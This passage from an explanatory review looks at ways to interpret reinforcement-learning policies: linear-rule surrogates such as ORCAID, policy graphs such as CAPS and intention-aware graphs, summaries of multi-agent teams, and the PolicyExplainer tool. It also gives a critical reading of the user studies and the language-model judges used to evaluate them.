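An experiment with a swinging pendulum shows how much the slanted cuts and linear rules each contribute. An ordinary tree of size about 110 earned 69% of the agent's reward. A tree of size 121 with slanted cuts and fixed actions earned 85%. A model of size 59 with both slanted cuts and linear rules earned 92%.

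### Reward, error and size on nine tasks

ORCAID's developers compared it with ordinary trees and with Cubist, an older program that also fits linear rules but cuts only parallel to the axes. In the table, reward is a percentage of the original agent's, and each figure is an average over nine fits.

| Task | ORCAID reward | ORCAID size | Tree reward | Tree size | Cubist reward | Cubist size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
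| Mountain Car | 98% | 24 | 99% | 185 | 97% | 49 |
| Pendulum | 92% | 59 | 93% | 1,625 | 95% | 250 |
| Lunar Lander | 90% | 316 | 39% | 4,099 | 88% | 1,161 |
| Pole on a cart | 84% | 19 | 85% | 848 | 82% | 27 |
| Double pole on a cart | 103% | 146 | 5% | 4,147 | 69% | 1,595 |
| Reaching arm | 80% | 457 | 56% | 3,328 | 81% | 4,820 |
| Swimmer | 90% | 62 | 95% | 2,384 | 101% | 2,761 |
| Hopper | 89% | 720 | 17% | 4,238 | 86% | 850 |
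| Running robot | 78% | 3,215 | 47% | 6,032 | 85% | 7,500 |

ORCAID had the smallest model of the three on every task. (RuleFit, another rule-based method, had smaller models on six tasks but earned less reward than ORCAID on all nine.) The advantage over ordinary trees is largest where the tree fails almost completely, as with the double pole, where fixed actions are a particular handicap because a slightly wrong force can topple it.

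The comparison with Cubist is closer. *ORCAID* concludes that its models earn at least as much reward as the others, but Cubist earned more on four tasks and was clearly ahead on the swimmer. Cubist also imitated the agent's actions with a lower average squared error on seven of the nine tasks. ORCAID had a lower error than the ordinary trees on seven tasks.

The sizes also depend on which version of each model the researchers selected. Cubist's swimmer model has 110 rules, but a version with 10 rules and a size of about 200 earned 95% of the agent's reward. ORCAID needed a size of 460 to earn as much.

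For the pole on a cart, a single Cubist rule for the whole state space earned 101% of the agent's reward with a size of 4. The researchers instead chose the version with four rules, which imitated the agent more closely but earned only 82%. Fidelity is again a poor guide to performance here, and the result also suggests that the task needs no partition.

Mountain Car may not need more than one region either. Pushing in whichever direction the car is already moving always adds energy, and a single rule can do this everywhere. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) reports that a single linear policy did about as well as the original agent on a version with 50 fixed forces. But a single Cubist rule earned only 32% on the ordinary version. The two experiments used different actions and fitting methods, so they don't directly conflict. Anyone who presents a map with 32 regions, or even two, should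 first check how well one rule does. If it does nearly as well, the borders between regions may be due more to the fitting method than to the agent.

The size measure also somewhat overstates the size of trees. The published figures match a formula that counts every state variable at each leaf, although a leaf stores only a fixed action. Counting only the stored numbers would reduce the lander's tree from 4,099 to roughly 3,000, which is still about nine times the size of ORCAID's model, so the conclusion holds.

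The rules can also help improve an agent. ORCAID's developers took regions from a surrogate, mirrored their borders (for example from left to right), and made the agent follow the surrogate's formulas inside the mirrored regions. If the reward rose, the agent had been acting badly there. On Lunar Lander, mirroring two regions at a time produced an improvement in all nine fits, and the largest gain in any of the lander tests was 8.2%. Ordinary trees also produced improvements in every fit, but had to be much deeper.

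Bewley and Lawry could have used a test like this to confirm that their lander was lopsided, but it does not prove that an agent treats left and right differently. The test mirrors the borders but not the formulas, so a gain only shows that the surrogate's formula worked better in that region than the agent's own choices.

### What model size leaves out

Researchers often use size as a stand-in for readability, but this mixes the task of working out one action with that of reading the whole policy. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* estimates the difficulty of the first by the time a computer needs to calculate an action step by step, and the difficulty of the second by the length of the policy written as a simple program. A large tree can do well on time and badly on length because calculating an action requires following only one path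 through it.

A smaller surrogate can be harder to use for predicting a single action, as in the case of two pendulum surrogates that earned nearly the same reward. An ORCAID model with four regions had a size of 32 and earned 88% of the agent's reward, while an ordinary tree of depth seven had a size of about 800 and earned 89%. Someone who wants an overview would surely prefer the four regions. But predicting one action with them takes two comparisons and seven or eight multiplications, with numbers such as −0.97 and 4.66. The tree takes at most seven comparisons and no arithmetic. This fits the studies mentioned earlier, in which people understood trees more easily than equations.

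Size also doesn't measure the work of finding the right region. The three-region Voronoi policy for Mountain Car has only 13 numbers, six in the codewords and seven in the rules, but the reader has to calculate three distances before using any rule.

The interactive tool that comes with ORCAID does this arithmetic and displays the resulting action with the region and its formula. Its developers suggest using it to explore what happens at the edge of a region, to check whether the rules fit physical intuition, and to find how far a variable must change before another region applies. It is well suited to this last use when only one variable changes. But the tool itself predicts the next action, so a user's correct answer would not show that they understood the agent.

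### Language models as judges

Six language models, rather than people, rated ORCAID's rules. They included Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and none was among the strongest available in 2026. Each model received a description of the task, two surrogates in text form, and instructions to act as an expert in robotics and control. It then rated both surrogates from 1 to 5 on 15 questions and chose a winner. The questions included whether a person could trace a decision, whether the regions made physical sense, and whether the number of parameters was justified.

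All six judges preferred ORCAID to the ordinary tree on seven of the nine tasks, and they split evenly on the other two. ORCAID won every verdict against Cubist on eight tasks and half the verdicts on the hopper. On the pendulum, ORCAID's average rating was 4.0, compared with 1.7 for the tree. One judge called the tree's policy a "chaotic patchwork".

These results are weak evidence that people would find the rules easier to use. Several of the questions are about the number of regions or parameters, so the ratings partly measure size again. ORCAID was also listed first every time, as Model A, and language models can rate an option higher because of its position. Swapping the order for half of the ratings would have been a simple way to check for this.

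The ratings also changed with the model shown alongside. ORCAID's model for the running robot averaged 2.6 next to a tree and 3.5 next to Cubist, although it was presumably the same model both times. Ratings that change this much measure the contrast between two texts better than the readability of either.

Most importantly, no judge had to predict an action. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) uses a test based on performance instead of opinion. One language model explains a program that plays a strategy game, and another tries to rebuild the program from the explanation. Deliberately obscured versions of the same programs scored lower, as they should. But this kind of test can't show what people find difficult, because someone watching a robot would struggle with eight multiplications that give a language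 model little trouble.

*ORCAID* describes checking the judges against human opinion as important but leaves a survey of people for future work. The closest existing evidence comes from Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*. They trained trees with short linear rules in their leaves to act as agents themselves, so the rules could not misrepresent a separate network. In their study, 34 participants rated these trees as easier to simulate, quicker to check and more interpretable than neural networks. Almost any readable set of rules should rate better in that comparison, since nobody can follow a large network by hand. A more informative study would give people the two pendulum surrogates and measure how quickly and accurately they predict the next action with each.

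## Graphs of regions and the moves between them

A linear rule gives the agent's next action but not where that action leads. A policy graph is meant to show where the agent goes. It draws each region as a circle, called a node, and joins the nodes with arrows that show how often the agent moves from one to another. TripleTree calculated the same kind of probabilities for moves between its boxes, but a policy graph leaves out the axes and shows only the nodes and arrows.

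The heater's graph would have three nodes, for off, half power and full power. The arrow from full power to off might be labelled 90%, and the one from full power to half power 10%, for the times when the frost ends before the room is warm. The coloured map could not show these probabilities. The graph would also be no more complicated if the agent read 20 variables instead of two, because its size depends only on the number of regions.

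The drawback is that the graph leaves out the borders between regions. A node's position on the page means nothing, so the reader can't see that full power ends at 21 °C indoors, or how much warmer the air outside would have to be before the heater dropped to half power. To predict the next move, the reader first has to find the node that contains the current state. The circles and arrows don't help with that, so each node needs a good description.

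### How Abstract Policy Graphs group states

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced a type of policy graph called an Abstract Policy Graph. The program that builds the graph needs the agent's policy, its value estimates and a recording of individual steps. The recording can come from training, because the program discards any step on which the finished agent would act differently.

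The program describes each state by yes-or-no features, such as whether the air outside is below −10 °C. It first puts all states with the same action in one group. It then looks for the feature that makes the most difference to value within any group, and splits that group into the states that have the feature and the states that don't. The importance of a feature is

(average value without it − average value with it) × √(share of states without it × share with it),

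ignoring any minus sign. Suppose that half of the full-power states are below −10 °C, and that the average value is −12 in those and −8 in the others. The importance is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If only 10% of the states were that cold, it would be 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The program keeps splitting until no feature in any group has an importance above a set threshold.

Topin and Veloso treat this number as the expected change in value when the feature changes. But the square root is never more than 0.5, so the actual difference is at least twice the importance. With a threshold of 1, the program would ignore a difference of 1.8 in an evenly divided group, and a difference of 5 that affected only 4% of the states. A node could therefore hide a rare but serious condition.

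The program calculates the probability on each arrow by counting steps in the recording. If 200 steps start in node A and 30 of them lead to node B, the arrow from A to B gets 15%. Steps that stay in A count too, and appear as an arrow from A back to itself. Steps that end the task lead to a separate final node.

Each node also has an exact description, which consists of its action and the features that the program used to separate it from the other nodes. This partly makes up for the missing borders. However, the program splits by action first, so the feature descriptions of two nodes with different actions could fit the same state. The reader would then need to know the agent's action to find the right node, and the action may be what they wanted to predict.

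### When the way in determines the way out

A reader can predict several moves ahead by multiplying the probabilities along the arrows. This works only if the next node depends on the current node and not on how the agent got there, which is called the Markov assumption. Topin and Veloso acknowledge that this assumption introduces errors. The assumption can fail even in a graph with three nodes.

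A hypothetical robot carries boxes between two rooms joined by a short corridor. In the left room it swaps a blue box for a red one, and in the right room it swaps a red box for a blue one. Each swap earns one point and leaves the robot in the corridor, facing the other room. In the corridor it always drives forward, so it goes from the left room to the corridor, the right room, the corridor, the left room and so on, without turning back.

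The two rooms get separate nodes because the robot's actions there differ. In the corridor, its action is the same in both directions, and so is the value, since the next point is always one step away. The direction therefore has an importance of zero, and the program puts all the corridor states in one node. The recording then produces these probabilities:

| From | To left room | To corridor | To right room |
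|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Corridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Right room | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A robot that has just left the left room never goes straight back, but the graph gives this a 50% chance. Checking overall averages would not reveal the mistake, because the graph is right that the robot spends half its time in the corridor and a quarter in each room over the long run. Splitting the corridor into two nodes, one for each direction of travel, would fix the mistake but bring the graph to four nodes. Anyone with the recording can look for nodes that need splitting by counting where the robot goes next from each node, separately for each node it came from.

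Ideally, all the states in a group would lead to the same actions at every later step, so the two directions in the corridor would belong to different groups. Topin and Veloso use value as a substitute because it is much easier to obtain. The substitute fails in this example because two different futures have exactly the same value.

The assumption can also distort how long the agent stays in a node. Suppose the heater always runs at full power for exactly ten steps. Nine of every ten steps stay in the node, so the node's arrow back to itself is labelled 90%. The graph then implies a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that the heater will still be at full power ten steps after it starts, when the true chance is zero. TripleTree avoids this by recording the average length of a visit separately.

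Topin and Veloso tested their graphs in an imaginary factory where the agent makes one item after another until it has made a target item. Some items require others, and making an item usually uses those up. If item 1 requires items 3 and 4, and item 3 requires item 4, the agent has to make item 4, then 3, then 4 again, then 1. One of the graphs, for a factory with different requirements, had a node containing all the states in which the agent held items 2 and 3. The node's action was to make item 1, which matched that factory's rules, so a person could use the node to check that the agent was following them.

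With 15 items there are 32,768 possible states. When making an item always used up its required items, the graphs consistently predicted the agent's later actions correctly. When chance decided which items survived, the predictions became gradually less accurate further ahead. The factory probably suits the Markov assumption because knowing the next item to make and the number of steps remaining helps a lot in predicting what the agent will do later. In the box example, knowing them doesn't help predict which room comes next.

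The graphs also stayed small. As the factories grew from 32 states to more than a billion, the number of nodes rose more slowly than the number of items. But Topin and Veloso calculated the policies exactly instead of training neural networks, and learned behaviour may be less regular. They were still running a user study when they published.

### CAPS and labels in plain English

McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) objected that readers could understand little of these graphs beyond their shape, because the nodes had no plain-language labels. They also found that the graphs could grow too large when the agent's choices were partly random. They proposed an alternative called CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries).

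The method starts with fewer than 500 recorded steps, each with the state, the action and the value. A clustering program adds artificial points spread evenly over the same space and grows a decision tree to separate real points from artificial ones. The tree's leaves become clusters where real points are dense, and each cluster becomes a node in the graph. Cutting the tree off at a higher level merges clusters, so the user can choose between a small graph and a detailed one.

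CAPS can also choose the level itself. It picks the level with the lowest sum of an error in the values, the average uncertainty about the action within a node, and a penalty for each node. If going one level deeper adds four nodes and lowers the first two terms by 0.3 in total, CAPS goes deeper only if the penalty is below 0.075 per node. A node can therefore contain several actions, and CAPS labels the arrows with each action and its probability.

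The labels come from short statements that the user writes in advance, such as "at the bottom" or "moving right slowly", each with a test that checks whether it is true of a state. CAPS uses a statement in a node's label if it is true of a large enough share of the node's states. It joins statements with "and" if they can both be true and tend to occur together, and otherwise with "or".

An older labelling method required a statement to be true of every state in a node, and it found no such statement for one node in a pole-balancing task. The CAPS label for the same node described an upright pole and a cart that could be anywhere except on the right and moving in either direction, which is a long description that rules out few states. CAPS labels describe what is common in a node rather than its boundaries, so a state near a border may fit the labels of two nodes or none.

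In Mountain Car, the graph was more helpful. This version of the task has three actions: accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither. From the bottom of the valley, the agent alternates between all three to build up momentum. Once the car is high on the left slope, the agent usually stops accelerating and lets the car roll down and up the other side. CAPS outlines this node in red as critical because the agent is unusually certain of its action there. (Certainty is only a rough sign of importance, since an agent can also be certain about a choice that hardly matters.)

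### Finding the node and reading the arrow

McCalmon and colleagues tested the two steps of using a policy graph separately. They showed paid online workers a single picture from Mountain Car and asked which node it belonged to, then revealed the correct node and asked what the agent would do next. One group had a CAPS graph, one had an Abstract Policy Graph, and one had a graph made with Zahavy and colleagues' clustering method, with a picture for each node. A fourth group had no graph and answered only the second question.

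| Graph | People | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Abstract Policy Graph | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Clusters with pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's summary gives 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best graph, but those figures cover only the 20 people in each group who took the longest. With everyone included, the figures are 70% and 16%, still a large difference.

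The 3% for people without a graph is far below the roughly 33% that guessing among three actions would give. Most people presumably expected the car to accelerate towards the goal. The researchers chose this task because the agent's behaviour is counter-intuitive, so the jump from 3% to 87% shows how well a graph can correct a mistaken expectation. The benefit would be smaller when people's first guess is right.

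The study also can't show that CAPS groups states better than the other two methods, because only the CAPS graph had labels in words. The lack of such labels may explain why only one of the 39 people with an Abstract Policy Graph found the correct node. But even after the researchers revealed the correct node, only 28% of this group chose the correct action, so the graph's size or layout may also have confused people. Putting CAPS labels on all three graphs would show how much the grouping itself matters.

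People given the CAPS graph mainly had trouble finding the right node. Ten of the 46 chose the wrong one, but the percentages imply that eight of those ten chose the correct action once they were told the right node, a correction they would not get in everyday use.

*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the work, adds the expected number of steps remaining and the probability of failure to each node. In a second study, students used a tool to ask "what if" questions, such as what would happen if the agent took a different action in a critical node. In Mountain Car, 43 of the 44 students correctly named the agent's action in a given node, and 35 correctly gave the number of steps to the goal. The students could read both answers from the graph in front of them, and the study had no comparison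 group.

Liu and colleagues also asked the students, before and after using the tool, how confident they were that they understood the agent. The paper's summary reports that confidence rose for 68.2% of users, but its table for Mountain Car shows that it rose for 21 of the 44 students (47.7%), fell for eight and did not change for 15. In a simpler grid world, confidence rose for 15 of 51 students and fell for ten.

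### Adding the agent's likely goals

An arrow shows what usually happens next but not what the agent might be trying to achieve. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) adds possible goals to the graph. The method needs only observations of the agent's actions and surroundings. A person writes the statements that describe each state, and the program builds the graph by counting, as before.

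The person then proposes "desires", which are guesses about what the agent is trying to do. Each desire has a set of states and an action that would fulfil it in those states. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues used Overcooked, a game in which two agents put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. For the desire to deliver soup, the states are those in which the agent is holding soup and facing the serving counter, and the action is to hand the soup over. The program checks how often the agent is in one of these states and how often it then takes the action.

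The agent usually cannot fulfil any desire immediately, so the program works backwards through the graph to calculate the probability that the agent will fulfil a given desire later. It calls this probability an intention. Suppose that an agent at the counter with soup delivers it 90% of the time and otherwise never will. If the agent reaches the counter from the doorway 80% of the time, and the doorway from the stove 50% of the time, and there are no other routes, its intention to deliver soup is 0.9 at the counter, 0.72 in the doorway and 0.36 at the stove.

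The user also sets a commitment threshold, below which the program does not attribute an intention to the agent. In this example, with a threshold of 0.5, the program attributes an intention to deliver soup when the agent is at the counter or in the doorway, but not when it is at the stove. With a threshold of 0.3, the program can also explain what the agent does at the stove, but from there the agent would fail to deliver the soup 64% of the time. Lowering the threshold lets the program explain more of the agent's behaviour, but makes the explanations less reliable.

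The program can then use the graph to answer three kinds of question. For one Overcooked state, its answer to what the agent intended to do was deliver soup, with an intention of 0.82. Its answer to how the agent would do this was a list of four actions: pick up the soup, move right, move down and hand it over. Its answer to why the agent would take the first action was that doing so would very probably increase the intention, by an expected 0.01. Such a small increase is a weak reason, but the user can at least see its size. The program can provide little information about an action that the agent never took in that state, so it often can't explain why the agent didn't do something else.

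Proposing desires can reveal how agents divide up their work. In a kitchen split into two separate halves, one trained agent often put onions in the pot but never delivered soup, which fits a layout that favours having one agent cook and the other serve. A different agent in the same kitchen never reached a state in which it could fulfil any of the proposed desires, so the graph could not explain any of its behaviour.

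Calling these probabilities intentions goes too far. The formula sets no time limit, so an agent that pressed buttons at random in a closed room would eventually press all of them and, over a long enough run, would be assigned a strong intention to press each one. The calculation also relies on the Markov assumption, so a node that merges two routes can make the calculated intention wrong at every node that leads to it.

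Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure interpretability as the share of time the agent has at least one intention above the threshold. This measures how often the program can give an answer, but doesn't test whether a person finds the answer useful.

### Charts and animations of robot teams

Graphs become much larger when several agents act together, because each node has to describe all of them. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) built a graph with 63 nodes and 577 arrows for three robots on a search-and-rescue mission. With five robots, the graph had 839 nodes and 4,985 arrows. The researchers considered such graphs too complex for people to read, so they used them to calculate summaries and answer written questions about the robots.

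To make a summary, the program multiplies the probabilities along each path from the start to the end of the mission and picks the most probable one. It would choose a path with two arrows of 70% (49% in total) over one with arrows of 90% and 50% (45%). It then keeps only the completed tasks and arranges them in a chart, with a row for each robot and a column for each stage. In one example, a drone and a ground robot rescue the victim, two ground robots clear an obstacle, and then the drone puts out a fire.

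The most probable path may still be unlikely. The path in this example had seven moves between eight nodes. If each move had a probability of 80%, the robots would follow the whole path only 21% of the time. Other paths may involve the same tasks in the same order, but the chart doesn't show how many do.

In one study, 116 people each answered two questions using charts and two using animations of the most probable path. A typical question was which robots had to work together to remove an obstacle. People got an average of 1.8 out of 2 right with the charts and 0.9 with the animations. The statistical test apparently treated each person's four answers as independent, but the difference is large. A chart shows the answer to such a question directly, while someone watching an animation has to notice the right moment and remember it.

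Participants also rated both formats on seven qualities, including understanding, satisfaction and trust. The charts scored significantly higher only on completeness. The animations averaged slightly higher on understanding, reliability and trust, but these differences were not significant. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people enjoyed watching the robots move and complete their tasks.

### Task order compared with side-by-side graphs

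Boggess, Kraus and Feng later studied teams in which each robot has its own policy and sees only its immediate surroundings. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026, first released in November 2025) summarises such teams with a method called Hasse Diagram Summarization (HDS). A Hasse diagram shows which things come before others and leaves the order open where it is unknown.

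Each node represents a task and the robots that completed it. The program goes through each robot's tasks in order and draws an arrow from each task to the next. If robot 1 does task A and then helps with C, and robot 2 does B and then helps with C, the diagram has arrows from A to C and from B to C, but none between A and B. If a third robot does A and then B, the program adds an arrow from A to B and removes the one from A to C, because the path through B already shows that order.

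Each diagram describes a single run, so an arrow from A to C shows only that a robot did A before C that time, not that it had to. The diagrams can also vary so much that 100 runs with nine robots and seven tasks produced 100 different ones.

For comparison, the researchers adapted CAPS to draw a separate policy graph for each robot and placed the graphs side by side. With nine robots, these graphs had 534 nodes in total, while an HDS diagram had eight. The graphs were larger partly because they covered all 100 runs, whereas each diagram covered only one.

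Twenty people used both methods and answered six questions with each. The questions asked which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another. Participants got an average of 4.25 questions right (71%) with HDS and 3.1 (52%) with the side-by-side graphs, a statistically significant difference. With HDS, they saw a table of which robots did which tasks and a list of rules about the order, for the three most frequent plans. They did not see a Hasse diagram, so the result supports tables and written rules more than the diagram.

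The ratings hardly differed. HDS was rated significantly higher on completeness but not on understanding, satisfaction, detail, actionability, reliability or trust. This is surprising because participants already knew how many questions they had answered correctly when they gave their ratings. The study had only 20 participants, so it could have missed modest differences. Boggess and colleagues also suggest that people liked the side-by-side graphs because they looked like familiar flowcharts.

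The side-by-side graphs can also mislead people without looking incomplete. Each one highlights what its own robot is most likely to do, but these actions may not go together. Suppose that a team has three plans:

| Share of runs | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Fights the fire | Rescues the victim |
| 30% | Clears the obstacle | Fights the fire |
| 30% | Clears the obstacle | Checks the stairs |

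Robot 1 is most likely to clear the obstacle (60%), and robot 2 is most likely to rescue the victim (40%), so the graphs highlight those two actions. But the robots never take these two actions in the same run. Each graph is correct and easy to read, yet a reader could be satisfied with them and still draw the wrong conclusion about the team. To avoid this, the reader has to compare the graphs and work out which actions occur together, and the graphs may not contain enough information to do so.

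Ratings and scores did agree in the researchers' other experiment, in which 21 people predicted robots' behaviour from written answers to questions such as "When do the robots do this task?" The new answers distinguished between things that had to happen first and things that might have to, while the older answers listed only those that had to. People made significantly more correct predictions with the new answers and rated them significantly higher on all seven qualities. Both versions were written text, so neither benefited from a more familiar or attractive format.

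## PolicyExplainer, a visual map tested against written explanations

Pictures and text usually differ in more than format, so comparing them is harder than comparing two sets of written answers. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) compared pictures with text in *Why?*, using PolicyExplainer, an interactive tool for people who know little about reinforcement learning. It combines a map of an agent's states with seven other panels. Users can ask why the agent takes an action, why it doesn't take a different one, and when it takes a given action.

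Mishra and colleagues applied the tool to three tasks. In Taxi, the agent picks up a passenger on a grid of 25 squares and drives to a destination. In StackBot, a robot carries two boxes to a goal. In the third task, the agent treats a simulated patient with HIV by giving either of two types of drug, both, or neither. The patient's state consists of six readings: the numbers of healthy and infected cells of two types, the amount of free virus, and the strength of the immune response. As Saulières notes, PolicyExplainer needs states described by features that people can interpret, so it would not work for an agent that plays Atari games from the screen.

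### From the map to a question

On the map for the HIV task, each state is a dot coloured by the treatment the agent chooses. An algorithm reduces the six readings to two coordinates so that patients with similar readings lie close together, although such maps can distort distances. The Atari maps were instead based on the network's internal numbers.

The readings can take any value, so there are too many possible states to plot. Mishra and colleagues kept the 568 states that scored highest on a measure of importance. A large cluster therefore doesn't mean the agent often meets such patients.

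Users can point at a dot to see its readings and treatment, but they select states in a different panel, which lists them in order of "criticality". This is

the value of the best action − the average value of all the actions.

If the four treatments have values of 10, 8, 7 and 3, the average is 7 and the criticality is 3. One very bad option can move a state up the list even if the agent has several good ones. With values of 10, 10, 10 and −10, the criticality is 5, although three of the four treatments are equally good.

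The user selects a group of states by dragging a marker along this list. One panel then draws each selected state as a line across six vertical scales, one for each reading. Another shows four small squares for each state, one for each treatment, shaded by that treatment's value. A coloured border marks the treatment the agent chose. The user can also click on a state to see the sequence of treatments that would follow.

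The user also asks questions through the squares. They click on the chosen treatment to ask why the agent chose it, and drag from there to another square to ask why it didn't choose that one instead. Both questions are about a single state. The user can click on the symbol for a treatment to ask when the agent uses it, which is a question about the whole policy.

In the published HIV example, the user first asks why the agent gives no drugs to one patient. The tool shows a coloured band running through the ranges of four of the six readings. The user then asks why the agent doesn't give a protease inhibitor (one of the two types of drug). A second band appears in another colour, sharing one reading with the first and differing on the rest. Finally, the user asks when the agent gives only a protease inhibitor, and the tool gives three rules, the first using three readings. A pie chart shows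 how many states each rule covers, and pointing at the chart highlights those states on the map.

### How the program finds its answers

The answers come from a decision tree that imitates the agent. For a "why" question, the program lists the ranges that bound the leaf containing the current state, as TripleTree does. These ranges form a rule for the action.

For a "why not" question, the program finds the most similar state in which the agent takes the action the user asked about, and shows the rules for both states. Suppose it is 19 °C indoors and 5 °C outdoors, the heater is at half power, and the user asks why it isn't at full power. The most similar full-power state has the same indoor temperature, but it is freezing outdoors. Both rules require the room to be below 21 °C and differ only on whether it is freezing outdoors, so the user can see that the outdoor temperature is the reason.

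The program measures similarity by the straight-line distance between the two lists of features. TripleTree rescales the features first, but Mishra and colleagues don't mention doing so. Without rescaling, a reading with large values, such as a cell count, could mostly determine which patient is nearest.

For a "when" question, the program finds every leaf of the tree with the chosen action and gives the rules for the three that contain the most states. This keeps the answer short but can leave out many of the states where the agent takes that action. For example, if the agent gives a drug in 100 states, and the tree divides them among three leaves of 30, 20 and 15 states and seven leaves of 5 states each, the answer covers only 65 of them. Someone who took the three rules as complete would make wrong predictions for the other 35.

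The tree agreed with the agent in at least 99% of states in each task. Mishra and colleagues deliberately fitted it as closely as possible because they measured agreement on the same states they used to build it. That makes sense for Taxi, which has only 500 states. But in the HIV task, the figure covers only the 568 selected states, so the rules could be much less accurate for other patients.

The StackBot example shows what kind of "why" question the tool can answer. The robot has room for two boxes, but Mishra and colleagues gave it a policy of carrying only one at a time. An imaginary user notices that the robot passes a second box without picking it up, and asks why. The answer shows that the robot picks up a box only if it isn't already carrying one. The user could use this rule to predict the robot's behaviour in many other states, but the rule describes the policy without explaining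 why the robot learned to be so cautious.

### Ten students and two interfaces

Mishra and colleagues compared PolicyExplainer with the method from Hayes and Shah's *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (2017), which lets robots answer questions about their behaviour in words. They adapted its code to answer the same three types of question and built a simple interface for it.

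Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning took part. Each used both tools, in an order balanced across participants. With each tool, a student received some training and then studied nine explanations of the Taxi agent, three for each type of question. The student told the researcher when they thought they understood an explanation, then described what it meant. At the end, they rated the tool from 1 to 7.

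| Measure | PolicyExplainer | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, "why" | 39.7 seconds | 97.8 seconds |
| Average time, "why not" | 58.5 seconds | 86.9 seconds |
| Average time, "when" | 56.2 seconds | 55.8 seconds |
| Median rating, easy to understand | 7 | 2 |
| Median rating, increased trust in the agent | 7 | 3 |
| Median rating, easy to process mentally | 7 | 2.5 |

The times for text include only the explanations that students finished. Some gave up partway through because the text was too long and difficult, and one said the explanations "made no sense so I gave up". The abandoned explanations were presumably among the hardest, so the averages probably understate how long the text took. Mishra and colleagues did not report a statistical test of the times.

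The students rated PolicyExplainer clearly better than the text. The study compared the ratings with the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares each of the ten ratings for one tool with each of the ten for the other. U is the number of these 100 comparisons in which the text was rated better, with ties counting as half. It was 0 for ease of understanding and for mental effort, and 2 for trust, with p below 0.005 each time. The test assumes that different people rated the two tools, whereas the same ten students rated both. The conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption, because a U of 0 means that all ten students rated PolicyExplainer better. If each had been equally likely to prefer either tool, the chance of all ten agreeing would be 1 in 512.

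Mishra and colleagues report that the students correctly interpreted every explanation they finished, apparently with both tools. The main difference in performance was therefore how often they gave up, but the paper doesn't give the number. With ten students and nine explanations each, there were 90 chances to give up on the text, and readers can't tell whether students did so 5 times or 40.

The test was also easy. Taxi is a simple task, and most people could guess that the agent drives towards the passenger. The study had no group without an explanation, so it can't show how well the students would have done with common sense alone. The students only had to describe an explanation in front of them, not predict the agent's action in a state they hadn't seen. The results show that they could read the explanation, but not that they could apply it elsewhere.

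The high ratings don't fill this gap. In the study by Towers and colleagues, even when people were very confident in answers based on a description of the agent's next action, they did no better than guessing (20.8% correct). In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), useful explanations significantly improved people's scores but not their ratings.

### Whether the map deserves the credit

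The two tools differed in content as well as presentation. The text listed every condition under which the agent would take an action, whereas PolicyExplainer showed one rule for a "why" question and at most three for a "when" question. A short list of written rules might have been just as easy to read as PolicyExplainer. The study also could not measure any harm from the conditions PolicyExplainer left out, because nobody had to make a prediction that depended on them.

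While studying PolicyExplainer's explanations, students could use its other panels, which showed the value of each action and an animation of the taxi's route. The text tool had only a simple page for asking questions. The students may also have guessed which tool the researchers had built, and the researcher was in the room while they used it.

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, made a cleaner comparison by showing participants the same decision tree as a drawing or as text. Participants predicted a car's actions better with the drawing but rated a text version as more useful.

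The map probably contributed little. The researchers chose the Taxi states in advance, so the students didn't need a map to find them, and the answers came from the tree. The map could at most show which other states a rule covered.

After the timed part, the students spent ten minutes exploring all three tasks with PolicyExplainer and rated seven of its features. The map panel, which the researchers call the policy summary, had the lowest average rating, at 5.9 out of 7, and the pictures of individual states had the highest, at 6.9. The map was only 0.1 below the next lowest feature, so the exact order means little, but nothing suggests that people liked the map most.

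The students' comments are consistent with these results. All ten found the pictures of states and routes helpful, four found the values of the actions intuitive, and two liked the list of critical states. None of the comments quoted in the paper is about the map. One student noticed that the rule for driving south before picking up the passenger didn't mention the destination. This is useful because it implies that a different destination would not change the action, but the student learned it from the explanation panel rather than the map.

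All ten students also found StackBot the most interesting task because the robot behaved unexpectedly. StackBot would have made a better test than Taxi, since someone relying on common sense would get the wrong answer. Mishra and colleagues say the explanations helped the students understand the robot, but they don't say how many worked out that it carried only one box at a time. They also didn't test whether the students would trust a badly trained agent less, which matters because an explanation that raises trust in every agent could do harm.

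### What three HIV researchers said

Mishra and colleagues also consulted three HIV and vaccine researchers over several weeks. Each had at least four years' experience but no technical knowledge of reinforcement learning. They discussed both tools by email and video call, mainly using the HIV task. All three researchers found PolicyExplainer easier to understand than the text and interpreted its explanations correctly. Someone who knew the tool well operated it for them while they decided what to look at, so their comments that it was easy to use don't show that they could have used it alone.

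Two of the three said that asking questions helped them consider other possibilities, and one singled out the "why not" questions. Another suggested replacing the action values with confidence levels. They also proposed making the agent adapt to a doctor's responses and adding more written notes to the screen for people outside computer science, and suggested that the tool could assist clinics in poor countries.

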